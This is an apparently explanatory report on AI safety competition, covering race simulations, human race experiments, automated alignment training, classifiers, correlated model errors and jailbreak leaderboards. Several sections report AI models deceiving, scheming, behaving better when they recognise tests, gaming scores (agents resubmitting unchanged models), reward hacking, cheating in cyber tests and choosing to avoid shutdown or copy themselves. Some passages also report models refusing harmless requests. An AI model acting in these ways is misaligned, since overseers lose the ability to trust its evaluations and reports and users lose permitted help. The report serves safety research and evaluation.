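In these simulations, any developer may race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks where each races only its neighbours. A grid in which each developer has four neighbours makes almost no difference. But in networks where a few developers have many links and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of short races.

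Hubs, the developers with many links, take part in many races, so they can earn more in total than their neighbours, who then copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results were almost the same as on the grid. The benefit therefore depends on developers copying those with the highest total earnings, even if those earnings reflect the number of races more than the success of the strategy.

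They also made some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. In long races, making just one of 1,000 developers permanently safe, the one at the largest hub, was usually enough to convert the entire population. This suggests concentrating safety efforts on a few influential companies, but an industry of four is too small to form such a network. Company A is the largest of the four by use, but all four compete with each other, and network structure doesn't help when every company competes with every other.

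More recent models also include AI users. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), creators choose whether to develop safely and users choose whether to adopt their products. Safe development has the advantage only when the punishment for unsafe development is at least about as large as the cost of safety. Longer relationships between users and creators increase the total gain from unsafe development, so they require larger penalties. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds media coverage to a similar game. Even with that coverage, a population made up entirely of unsafe creators may still be stable.

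All these models assume that a developer can copy another's safety strategy at once. In practice, a developer can see that a competitor is profitable without knowing how the competitor's monitoring works, and might need months to build its own. The simulations also use illustrative values for speed, risk and profit. They can show which conditions favour the spread of safety, but not how quickly a particular technique would pass from one developer to another.

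### People playing AI companies

Real people might not copy whatever earns the most. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company one step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average length of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

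The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Players' willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour in the race either.

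The payoffs help explain this. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, they win the whole prize and face only one ninth of the maximum risk. Their expected earnings rise to about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 if it is 90 percent. Raising the maximum risk greatly reduces the payoff from constant risk-taking but hardly changes the incentive to take one more risk than the rival.

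A third group, with a 10 percent maximum, chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with a 60 percent maximum. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in how often the groups chose unsafe development was no longer statistically significant.

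The study's main findings come from unplanned analyses, in which players tended to match their rivals' choices. In a level race, if a player who had just chosen safe development had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe next after a safe move by the rival, an unsafe move by the rival raised that chance to about 65 percent. In the planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the chance rises only to about 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent matching may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

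The paper's evidence that falling behind leads to risk-taking is weaker than its title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when players' first-round choices are excluded. The estimated effect reverses after a player's own unsafe move, with players who were ahead somewhat more likely to take another risk.

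Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when earnings have very little influence on which strategy players copy. People in this experiment were much less predictable than the developers in the earlier simulations.

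If companies do match each other, B might become more careful after seeing A's precautions, or less careful after seeing D release a model without any. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger among four companies, because each player had only one rival.

### Coordination when the least careful decides

Economists test behaviour under the weakest-link rule in minimum-effort games. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes an experiment from 2001 by Goeree and Holt, in which two players each choose an effort $e$ between 110 and 170 and earn

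$$\min(e_1, e_2) - c\,e_i,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit of effort. Any level that both players choose is an equilibrium, but both would earn most at 170.

When players lost 0.1 points per unit of effort ($c = 0.1$), they coordinated well, at 170. When they lost 0.9 points per unit ($c = 0.9$), they chose 110 about half the time. The equilibria are the same in both versions, but a player who chooses more effort than their partner loses many more points in the second. If the partner chooses 110, a player who chooses 170 instead of 110 loses 6 points in the first version and 54 in the second.

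If the others choose either 110 or 170, choosing 170 is worthwhile only when the chance that all of them choose 170 is greater than the effort cost $c$. High effort is therefore harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and each other player independently chooses 170 with a probability of 90 percent. Choosing 170 is worthwhile with one partner but not with three, because the chance that all three choose it is only 73 percent. Standard theory doesn't predict that effort cost or group size will matter, since neither changes the set of equilibria, but *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (2016) notes that people's behaviour in experiments departs from the theory.

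This suggests that cheaper safety techniques could both save AI companies money and make them more willing to be careful first. If a free, well-tested monitoring system made care less expensive, A would lose less by being careful while D was not, and might start without a guarantee from D. A would still have to trust D to follow.

Starting small might build that trust. *One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a weakest-link experiment in which the stake can change each period. Players who contribute get back double if everyone in the group contributes, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the stake, a risk-neutral player should therefore contribute if the chance that all the others will is above one half. But when the stake is low, players lose less while finding out who can be trusted. Companies could similarly begin by sharing incident reports before they agreed to delay a release for each other.

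### From players to companies

Laboratory games are most useful for testing rules. Researchers can randomly assign people to races with and without a sanction and see whether the sanction changes their choices, which nobody can do with AI companies. The results can show that a rule works only if players calculate perfectly, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent at a particular AI company.

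Players in laboratory games may not behave as companies do, partly because the stakes differ. A person playing for £2 over 20 minutes has no investors, safety team or lasting reputation to consider. These might make companies more careful than players, or less careful if investors want speed, so it is unclear whether the games overestimate or underestimate how much care companies take.

The information players had is probably more important. After every round, Fernández Domingos and Han showed players their rival's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. AI companies see each other's products but much less of each other's precautions, so they may respond to what they suspect rivals are doing. Researchers could test whether openness makes matching more or less dangerous by hiding rivals' safety choices from some groups.

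Only the player who had taken the risk lost money from a setback in this race, so the results also don't show how people behave when one company's disaster harms everyone. Varying who bears the loss would make the game much more like a shared catastrophe.

Language models can play such games thousands of times at little cost, which makes them tempting substitutes for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven model versions in races of two to five players and compared the two-player races with published human data and an evolutionary benchmark. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic could change their later moves, so a simulated industry could look safer or more reckless without any change in the rules or its players' incentives.

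## Experiments on AI systems

In simulations of AI companies, the modeller decides in advance how much each technique helps. Experiments on real AI models can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. They show how much a technique reduces failures on a test, whether different companies' models make the same mistakes, and how well a small test predicts what happens when a model is used very heavily.

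### Training against known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the research. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried again after seeing the score. They trained small open-weight models from several developers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

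Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 1, the share of the safety gap that a method closes is

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

If a method raises the share of test cases a model handles safely from 60 to 90 percent, it closes 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The model's failure rate falls by the same proportion, from 40 to 10 percent, so on a benchmark of this kind the share of the gap closed measures the safety gain, though only for that test. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across all the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

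According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. In one run on deception, the best method closed 82 percent. Six experienced researchers proposed methods that closed 20 percent on average, but they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so luck probably accounts for part of it.

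The gains varied more in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model improvises conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. A judge then grades the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the chosen method for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material that a model is processing) lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the way to 1. The method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way. These scores are grades rather than counts of failures, so they aren't directly comparable with the benchmark results. Even so, an estimate of industry risk that used the 82 percent figure for deception would probably be too optimistic.

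Training also made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect modest losses. The check on following instructions reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Those scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's summary says the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but these results don't support that claim.

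A model can score higher on safety by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on GLM-4-32B, a larger open-weight model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests noticeably more often than the original did. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on their combined safety scale, while the best rejected version scored 48. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. A company that was willing to refuse more harmless requests could therefore report a much larger safety gain.

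### Whether a fix carries over

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This transfer seems to depend on using several benchmarks during the search. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71 percent of its gap. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of one gap and widened the other by 12 percent. On average, agents that worked on one jailbreak benchmark at a time also made large gains on it and almost none on others. A company's gain on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a gain in its products.

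The methods kept working when Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Only the training recipe carried over, so each new model needed its own training run. About three quarters of the methods built training examples from the target model's own answers. These methods should be easier for other companies to copy, since a company could generate the examples from its own model.

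The size comparison doesn't show that a safety method developed on one company's model would work on another's. Researchers could test this by applying the method to a rival's model of similar size and comparing the gains. The result would matter a great deal for the spread of safety methods between companies, because companies differ in training data and earlier safety work as well as model size.

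One experiment tested a model closer to a commercial system. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap with roughly 2,400 examples, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Both models came from the same company, and the audit covered only the failures that the training was meant to fix. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies often use to train models further.

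If the result holds elsewhere, company D in the four-company example could catch up cheaply on well-known failures. Running one research agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. But D would need good benchmarks for its particular problems.

Some safety problems have no reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company could then be confident in a model that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Checking for cheating is less helpful against honest mistakes that look like good research.

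### Models that notice the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The share of o3's test runs with covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. They didn't apply the training to other companies' models.

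The trained models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Part of the 97 percent reduction may therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, and that part would disappear in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their runs on larger models by rejecting versions that showed more signs of recognising an audit. But their check depends on what a model writes, so a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it would pass.

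A test's format can also hide failures. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's argument that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first but help after the user gradually changes the context, and a test that stops at the first refusal would count this as a success.

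### Filters against misuse

Classifiers are filters that look for harmful requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions on Claude models by paying people to try to get around the filters. Each attacker tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

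| Filter | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the older filter | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: checks requests and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Checks answers together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
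| Final: adds a detector inside the model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version had a 73 percent lower rate of serious vulnerabilities than the older filter, which suggests it is safer, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimate rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the older filter's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the filters protected different Claude models.

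The fall in cost is much clearer. Anthropic says its first classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs. If the older filter in the table cost about the same, the final version would add less than 1 percent, which would make it easier for rivals to adopt.

The same approach can still inconvenience customers if a company sets it cautiously. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models, which blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. SecurityWeek reported the company's claims that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks had produced no universal jailbreak and that at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. A later update reduced biology-related switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The update was meant to remove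 false alarms, so many of the earlier switches had probably affected people with harmless questions.

Cunningham and colleagues tested only Claude models. The detector in the final version reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so another company would have to train its own. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the filter out.

A lower rate of vulnerabilities also doesn't reduce misuse in proportion. At the measured rates, attackers would need about 198,000 attempts to find a serious vulnerability in the final version, nearly four times the 53,000 or so needed for the older one. But once someone had found an attack, others could reuse it until the company responded. The harm prevented would depend on how many attackers gave up, how quickly the company fixed the problem and whether a rival's model was easier to misuse.

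### From test results to the four companies

Suppose deception causes a tenth of A's harmful failures and a new training method reduces deception by 82 percent in real use, as it did on the benchmarks. A's total failure rate would fall by 8.2 percent, from 10 to about 9.2 per million tasks. Ordinary harm across the industry would fall from 17 to 16.7. If deception caused a tenth of failures at all four companies and each reduced it by 82 percent, ordinary harm would fall to 15.6.

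If the real reduction in deception were only 28 percent, ordinary harm would fall to 16.9 with A alone and to 16.5 with all four. The share of failures caused by deception matters just as much as the size of the reduction, but the experiments don't measure that share, and the figure of one tenth used here is invented. Benchmarks contain failures that researchers chose to study, so they don't show how common each failure is among a company's customers or how much damage it does.

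These examples also assume that the method doesn't create other failures. For example, if poorer instruction-following made coding agents delete the wrong files more often, total harm would fall by less and could even rise.

### How often models make the same mistakes

A rival's model is useful for checking a company's own model only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, using more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in each case. It measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

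On the Helm leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same answer on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm implies that two models of average accuracy would give the same answer to about 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and that two models each one standard deviation above average would do so for 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A customer who buys from two leading suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected. One pair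 of models, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

Suppose a hospital accepts an answer only if two models agree on it, and each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions. If an error by one model doesn't make an error by the other more likely, both are wrong on 1 percent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the hospital accepts a wrong answer on 0.6 percent of questions. That is nearly twice the 0.33 percent expected if the models picked wrong answers at random, but far below the 10 percent with one model.

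If both models were always wrong on the same questions, the hospital would accept wrong answers 6 percent of the time. So the hospital also needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same question, which the agreement measure doesn't show by itself.

Kim and colleagues ran a hiring experiment that is closer to a whole industry. They used 20 language models to rank job applicants and simulated up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. By this measure, the 20 firms gave applicants about as many chances as five or six independent firms would. Some of the overlap in rejections is reasonable, since an applicant may be unqualified, and some firms could draw the same model.

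Dung and Mai's ten safeguards either failed independently or all failed together, but real filters probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of all attacks, but the second misses 40 percent of those that get past the first. Adding the second filter still reduces the share of attacks that succeed from 10 percent to 4 percent, but it would reduce it to 1 percent if the filters failed independently.

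Cunningham and colleagues made layers of protection less alike by combining a filter that reads a conversation's text with a detector inside the model. This pair stopped more attacks than two text filters did and used less compute. The two text filters gave fairly similar results, while the detector's errors were more independent. All three were trained on similar data, so a different method can add protection even without different data.

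Shared mistakes also affect measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers it shared with them as correct. In Chen and colleagues' main audits, a Claude model conducted the conversations and graded the results, and other Claude models had designed the training. If Claude models share blind spots, the grader could miss faults that the designers also missed. Repeating the audits with another company's model as the grader would help show whether this happened.

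Kim and colleagues studied models' errors on exam questions and job applications, and harmful failures might overlap more or less than those errors do. Their results are good evidence against assuming that companies' models fail independently, but they don't provide a correlation that can be used directly to calculate catastrophe risk.

### Forecasting rare failures

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer. A model may refuse the same request 999 times and answer it once, so recording that one in a thousand chance provides more information than recording a single refusal.

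Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, either by asking it many times or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. This spreads out the very small probabilities so that the highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries.
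3. Fit a line to the ten highest scores, $\psi(n) = c + d\log n$, where $\psi(n)$ is the score that about one query in $n$ exceeds.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use and convert the score back into a probability, $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same number, here three quarters. The forecast is then 0.56 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2 percent for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries, each asked once, would probably have produced no harmful answers.

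The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel form, and found it often fitted their data well. However, ten points are few for a long extrapolation, and one unusual query can tilt the line.

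The forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were more successful than the others. Across all the sample sizes for misuse, 72 percent of forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten, but some of the rest missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

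Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model in multiple-choice scenarios would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set the model's role, such as health assistant or sales assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent with real tools.

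An error of a factor of ten is acceptable when a company needs to know whether a failure is likely to occur at all, but it is too large for tracking most safety gains. If D's true rate is 60 failures per million tasks, a forecast anywhere from 6 to 600 would count as accurate by this standard, so it couldn't show whether D had halved its rate. Researchers could test whether forecasts from the same queries before and after a change share some of their errors, which might make the comparison more precise.

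The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new uses for a model. An industry-wide forecast would need separate samples from A, B, C and D, because a coding company's queries are a poor guide to those at a company that sells companion chatbots. Jones and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. The example's 29 percent chance of harm from the worst query requires extending the line by a factor of a million, from 1,000 queries to a billion.

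Companies could improve such forecasts after release by measuring the most dangerous real queries and refitting the line as use grows. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest probability of a harmful answer seen so far as a warning signal. The company could then act before such an answer appeared, unless a single new kind of query suddenly raised the risk.

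## Measured differences between deployed systems

In the four-company example, the least safe company fails six times as often as the safest. Tests of real products find gaps that are much larger for some kinds of failure and much smaller for others. The size of these gaps helps determine where a safety gain would do the most good.

### The cost of breaking a safeguard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, tried the same 1,500 attacks on a leading model from each of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program randomly combined known techniques to create 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The harmful requests in the attacks concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

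The goal was to find universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable attacks that get a model to help with at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one of these five domains. Each attack had to work on half of a small sample of requests, then half of a larger sample, before it was tested on all 72 requests in the domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
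|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure, from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), is a statistical lower limit, an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists. The hundredfold gap in the title applies to Grok, while Gemini's cost is about a fiftieth of the limit.

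The cost gap is also wider than the gap in how common jailbreaks are. After 1,000 random attacks without a success, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Grok's share was 6.3 percent, 21 times that limit. The rest of the cost difference presumably comes from other parts of the calculation, such as the price of using each model.

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. Claude and GPT may therefore still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker.

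The conditions were nearly the same for all four models. Timm and colleagues tested Gemini two weeks before the others and set a lower limit on the length of its answers, but they found that the limit cut off fewer than one answer in 1,000. They also screened Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting, which should have made those models slightly easier to break.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Compared with human graders, the automatic graders missed 24 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counted 2 percent of failed ones as successful. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent on average and usually fall below the cutoff.

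### Defences that rivals already use

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness in the test belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. If that is right, the main problem is that existing defences have not spread to every developer, and Google and xAI could make their models much harder to misuse by adopting them.

Copying the safeguards could still take time. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The two companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack in the test. If rivals could match the very cheap filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested, running costs are less likely to be the obstacle, at least for a company of Google's size.

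FAR.AI has not repeated the attacks on Grok or Gemini with these defences installed. That experiment would show how much of the gap comes from missing safeguards and how much from the models' own training. It would also show how many harmless requests the new filters blocked, which could matter more to a company than the computing cost of running them.

Progress can be uneven within one company. The expert attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biological threats on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

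FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their defences. It plans to update the ranking as new models appear. Grok 4.7 High came third, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a more recent ranking by the security vendor F5. That may reflect better safeguards at xAI, but F5 uses its own tests, so the ranking doesn't show how Grok 4.7 would do against FAR.AI's attacks.

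The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. This helps the companies that cooperate, but their rivals benefit only if they also learn from this work.

### Different tests, different rankings

A jailbreak test covers only deliberate misuse, and its result depends on how hard the attacker tries. In *Proprietary Problems*, security researchers at the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, measured two other failures, prompt injection and reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing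 the task. The AI Security Institute counted how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Failure | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helps after a single harmful prompt (Cisco) | 2.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.9%, highest of 15 models |
| Helps a persistent attacker (Cisco) | 7.9%, Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 88.3%, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning |
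| Reward hacking (Gray Swan) | 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Obeys hidden instructions within 15 attacks (Gray Swan) | 2.3%, Gemini 4 Argon | 94.3%, Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
| Cheats in cyber tests (AI Security Institute) | 7.8%, Claude Mythos Preview | 14.1%, GPT-5.4 |

Nova 2 Lite resisted persistent attackers better than any other model in Cisco's study, although it did relatively badly on single prompts. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with single prompts but 24.7 percent of the time when attackers persisted. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would choose the wrong model for a product that strangers can talk to at length.

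One Google model had the best result for prompt injection, and another had one of the worst for reward hacking. But this doesn't show that progress on one failure worsened the other. Failure rates can differ between a company's models, and even between settings of the same model. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of persistent attacks by 45 percentage points. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that no public benchmark or model documentation that Cisco reviewed mentioned such a difference.

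The gap in cheating is less than twofold, far smaller than the other gaps, but the institute tested models from only two companies, both of which do well in FAR.AI's ranking. The institute found no clear link between cheating and ability. Training seemed to matter more, which suggests that companies can reduce cheating without making their models less capable. The rates are lower limits because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

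Test results are reasonably comparable only when the testers ran the same test with the same attacks, settings and grading for every model. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3 percent for prompt injection doesn't show that it is safer than Nova 2 Lite, which scored 7.9 percent, because the two figures measure different failures under different amounts of pressure.

### Grades for whole companies

A company can have respectable safety procedures and still sell a model that is easy to misuse. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index of company practices, Google DeepMind scored 2.01, not far below OpenAI's 2.28, and both received a C+ for risk assessment. But finding a universal jailbreak cost less than $300 on Google's model and more than $14,200 on OpenAI's.

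The overall grade can also mislead readers concerned mainly with ordinary harm, because it combines grades for different kinds of risk. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place but received a D- for current harms, while the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which ranked below it, each received a C-. For existential safety, which relates more closely to the risk of a shared catastrophe, the best grade was a D+.

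Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute averages their grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before FAR.AI's tests. Mistral, which releases open models and came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

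### From a test score to a chance of harm

Even a perfect jailbreak test would measure only one step on the way to harm. For deliberate misuse at one company over a year,

$$\text{expected harm} = M \times j \times u \times a \times h,$$

where $M$ is the number of people who try to misuse the system, $j$ the chance that they get an answer, $u$ the chance that the answer is correct and really helps them, $a$ the chance that they then carry out an attack, and $h$ the average damage. FAR.AI and Cisco measured versions of $j$. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

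Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse each of two systems. The first system answers 10 percent of them and the second answers 80 percent. Half the answers are useful, and one in 10,000 people who get a useful answer carries out an attack. The expected number of attacks is then 0.005 a year for the first system and 0.04 for the second. If one in 100 carried out an attack instead, both numbers would be 100 times higher, but neither system's test score would change.

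The eightfold difference between the companies would remain the same after that change, but only because the example assumes that equal numbers of equally capable people try each system. Attackers who know which system is weaker will probably target it, which would widen the gap.

There is little evidence on how often people try to misuse deployed models. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reported that hundreds of users have asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides. It isn't clear how many were curious, how many were testing the filters and how many meant harm. The number of attempts is known for the AI Security Institute's tests. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported more than 62,000 harmful responses in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4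 percent, and every model was vulnerable. That figure doesn't measure the failure rate of ordinary conversations, because the attackers were trying to break the models.

### Where the use is

The sum for ordinary harm requires every company's share of use, but no public count appears to give this. Companies' own numbers don't measure the same thing. According to F5 (2026), Anthropic described one of its models as serving hundreds of millions of people, but one person might ask a chatbot a question a week while another runs agents that complete thousands of tasks a day. Measuring use by revenue gives more weight to expensive models and paying customers than to free use.

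Open-weight models make the count even harder because developers know little about what people do with copies on their own hardware, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A ranking by revenue or registered users could therefore greatly understate an open-weight developer's importance.

The missing numbers matter most for the least safe companies. The table uses the same failure rates as the four-company example but shifts usage between companies A and D.

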